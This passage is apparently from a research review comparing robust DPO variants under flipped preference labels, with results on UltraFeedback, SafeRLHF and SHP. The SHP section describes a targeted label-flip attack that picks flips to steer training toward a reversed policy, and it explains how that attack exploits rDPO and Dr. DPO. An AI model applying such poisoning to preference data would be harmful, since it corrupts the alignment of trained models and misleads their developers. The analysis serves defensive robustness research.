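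Reliability-weighted DPO had the lowest average error, 0.381, over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The exact loss for a constant flip rate was close at 0.385 and needs only one setting for the whole dataset.

Random flips affected the length of the estimated reward weights much more than their direction. The average angle between the estimated and true weights was about 22 degrees for DPO and between 21 and 22 degrees for the other methods. Since the direction determines how a linear reward ranks outputs, the corrections hardly changed the rankings and mainly restored the size of the reward gaps.

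Flips that depend on the outputs' features can also change the learned preference direction. Luo and colleagues tested this by making flips more common for outputs that differed in a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 20% flips and skewed features, the angle between the learned and true directions was 24 degrees for DPO and 22 degrees for reliability-weighted DPO. With 40% flips, it was about 58 degrees for both, and no method recovered the true direction.

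*When Human Preferences Flip* addresses this kind of corruption with FA-DPO, a method that estimates a separate flip probability for every pair. The paper's experiments use flips that depend on the pair, so their results don't belong in the same table as those for constant-rate flips. None of the studies in the table included FA-DPO, so it is hard to rank against the methods they tested.

The results also depend heavily on tuning. Luo and colleagues set aside 20% of the simulated comparisons, kept their correct labels and used them to choose each method's settings. With 10% random flips, reliability-weighted DPO tuned this way had an error of 0.23. With its cut fixed at 0.85, the value used in the main language-model test, its error was 0.41, worse than DPO's 0.36. A developer who doesn't trust the labels may have no clean comparisons to tune on.

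### UltraFeedback: win rate and accuracy disagree

In the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained each model for two passes through the data and ran most settings with three random seeds. Each model then answered 2,000 prompts, and an AI reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

DPO's win rate was 50.0% without flips and fell to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Reliability-weighted DPO stayed between 52.8% and 55.1%, and PLC-DPO stayed close to 54%. Both rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate, but rDPO did better than DPO and cDPO did worse.

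Here, flipping 10% of the preferences reduced DPO's win rate by about 8% of its original value, a smaller drop than an earlier result might suggest. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which 10% more flips could reduce the win rate by 30%. Datasets, models and opponents differ too much between tests for one figure to apply to all of them.

The stability of reliability-weighted DPO's win rate also depends on how long training lasts. After one pass, with a different cut, its win rate fell from 48.8% with no flipped preferences to 31.6% with 30% flipped, while PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights depend on the policy's own reward gaps, which become clearer during the second pass.

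The methods rank very differently on accuracy. With 30% flips, cDPO put the preferred answer ahead in 66.9% of held-out comparisons with original labels, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 61.2% for reliability-weighted DPO. A method can do well on accuracy and badly on win rate, or the reverse, because accuracy measures how the policy ranks two existing answers, while win rate measures the new answers it writes.

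How far the policy moves from the reference may explain part of the conflict. cDPO weakens every label's effect on the policy and rDPO strengthens it, and their win rates lie on opposite sides of DPO's. A second pass through the data also usually moves the policy further, and it raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0% when no labels were flipped. The judge may therefore prefer answers from policies that have moved further. If so, part of the robust methods' advantage is unrelated to flips. A fairer test would choose β and the training length separately for each method.

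If the original UltraFeedback labels contain many errors, that could also explain why reliability-weighted DPO and PLC-DPO both beat DPO before the researchers added any flips. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### SafeRLHF: a large lead before any flips

CompassDPO had the highest win rate in the SafeRLHF test at every flip rate, followed by Dr. DPO.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
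|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

CompassDPO's win rate fell 4.8 percentage points between 0% and 30% flips, and DPO's fell only 2.4, so the win rates don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that CompassDPO degrades more gracefully than the other methods. DPO's win rate had less room to fall, because Pythia's was 40.2% before any preference training. But CompassDPO led DPO by 15.7 points without flips and by 13.3 points with 30% flips, so most of its lead can't come from handling the added flips.

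The rate of unsafe answers gives more support to their conclusion. According to one automated judge, it rose from 13% to 22% for CompassDPO, from 17% to 32% for Dr. DPO and from 57% to 69% for DPO. When Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO's two parts separately on the original labels, limiting large losses helped more than mixing in reversed labels.

Most of the robust methods also clearly beat DPO on larger models with the original labels. On Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 59.5% for cDPO, 69.2% for DPO, 82.1% for rDPO, 82.5% for Dr. DPO and 84.0% for CompassDPO. The order was the same on Qwen2.5-7B. As in the UltraFeedback test, cDPO did worse than DPO and rDPO did better, but here no labels were artificially flipped. Liu and colleagues didn't report tests with flipped labels for these larger models.

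### SHP: random flips and an attacker's flips

In the SHP experiments, the ranking of rDPO and DPO depended on whether the flips were random or targeted. With 30% random flips, rDPO had a divergence of 0.010, about a quarter of DPO's. With 30% targeted flips, its divergence was 1.079, almost four times DPO's.

The attack starts from a target policy whose weights are as far from the reference as those DPO learns from the original labels, but in the opposite direction. The attacker then picks label flips, one at a time, that best cancel the gradient from the original labels at that target. Because the flips are chosen for their combined effect, they don't have the average effect that rDPO subtracts.

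rDPO's stronger pull also helps an organized attack. With an assumed flip rate of 0.3, reversing a label shifts the rDPO gradient 2.5 times as much as the plain DPO gradient.

Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. With β′ = 1, as in the experiment, it weights each comparison in proportion to the model's probability for the recorded result. A label with a probability of 95% therefore counts 19 times as much as one with 5%. Once targeted flips have changed the model, it can give unflipped labels low probabilities, which reduces their influence.

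Trim-K works well when the flipped pairs are the ones with the highest impact scores, because those are the pairs it removes. In another test, the researchers flipped the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. Trim-K's divergence was 0.018, compared with 0.155 for DPO, 0.304 for rDPO and 0.423 for Dr. DPO. But under the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many unflipped ones, and did slightly worse than DPO.

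Adding a penalty reduced DPO's divergence under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it further, to 0.118, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. On unflipped data, however, the penalty alone caused a divergence of 0.069. WDPO, a method designed for differences between the training data and later use, had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, at 0.103. Its divergence was about 0.10 in every test, with or without flips.

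The researchers also ran the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured divergence over two answers per prompt instead of 100, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Dataset | Targeted flips | DPO | DPO with a penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
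| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When 5% of the preferences were flipped, plain DPO did at least as well as every defence in the table. When 30% were flipped, the penalty helped on all three datasets, and Trim-K added little to it. Without the penalty, Trim-K did worse than plain DPO on all three.

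Trim-K's guarantee requires K to be at least as large as the number of flips. But when the researchers fixed the targeted attack at 20% and looked for the K that kept the policy closest to clean-label DPO, the best value for Trim-K without a penalty was zero in eight of nine runs. A K large enough for the guarantee can therefore be a poor choice in practice. The researchers needed the clean-label policy to find the best K, and a developer under attack wouldn't have that policy.

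A preliminary test replaced the log-linear policy with a small neural network on fixed features. Under 30% targeted flips, Trim-K with a penalty had a divergence of 0.115, against 0.141 for DPO with the same penalty. Recomputing the impact scores during training lowered Trim-K's divergence to 0.106. This suggests the approach isn't limited to log-linear policies, although the network had only eight hidden units.

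### Why Dr. DPO looks good in one test and bad in another

With 30% of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO had twice DPO's divergence on SHP, but its win rate on SafeRLHF was 11 points higher than DPO's. The two tests used different models and data, and they also measured success differently. Divergence is the distance from the policy that DPO learns from the original labels, so any departure from that policy counts as harm, even an improvement.

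Divergence helps show whether an attack changed the result of training, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* itself points out. A win rate measures quality in the judge's view, though it can rise because of changes unrelated to the false labels.

### Original errors and automated judges

The flip rates in these experiments include only the flips that researchers added. Suppose 20% of the original labels were already wrong and researchers flipped a random 30% of all labels. Some of those flips would correct existing errors, so the final error rate would be 0.2 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 38%. rDPO with an assumed rate of 30% would correct too little. The "clean" baseline would also contain errors, which would make it easier to outperform.

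Random flips are also a milder test than errors that real raters share, which the feature-dependent simulations suggest are much harder to repair.

AI judges add further uncertainty. In the SafeRLHF test without flips, both judges rated CompassDPO safer than DPO, but MD-Judge classified 57% of the DPO model's answers as unsafe, while Nemotron Safety Guard classified only 19% that way. In the UltraFeedback test, AI models supplied both the original preferences and the final verdicts, so the results show agreement between automated systems more directly than satisfaction among people.

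The language models in the flip tests had 1.5 and 2.8 billion weights, while the SHP policy had only 384 weights. Larger models may be better at detecting false labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but they can also memorize more individual errors. The results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B don't show which effect is stronger, because Liu and colleagues trained those models only on the original labels.
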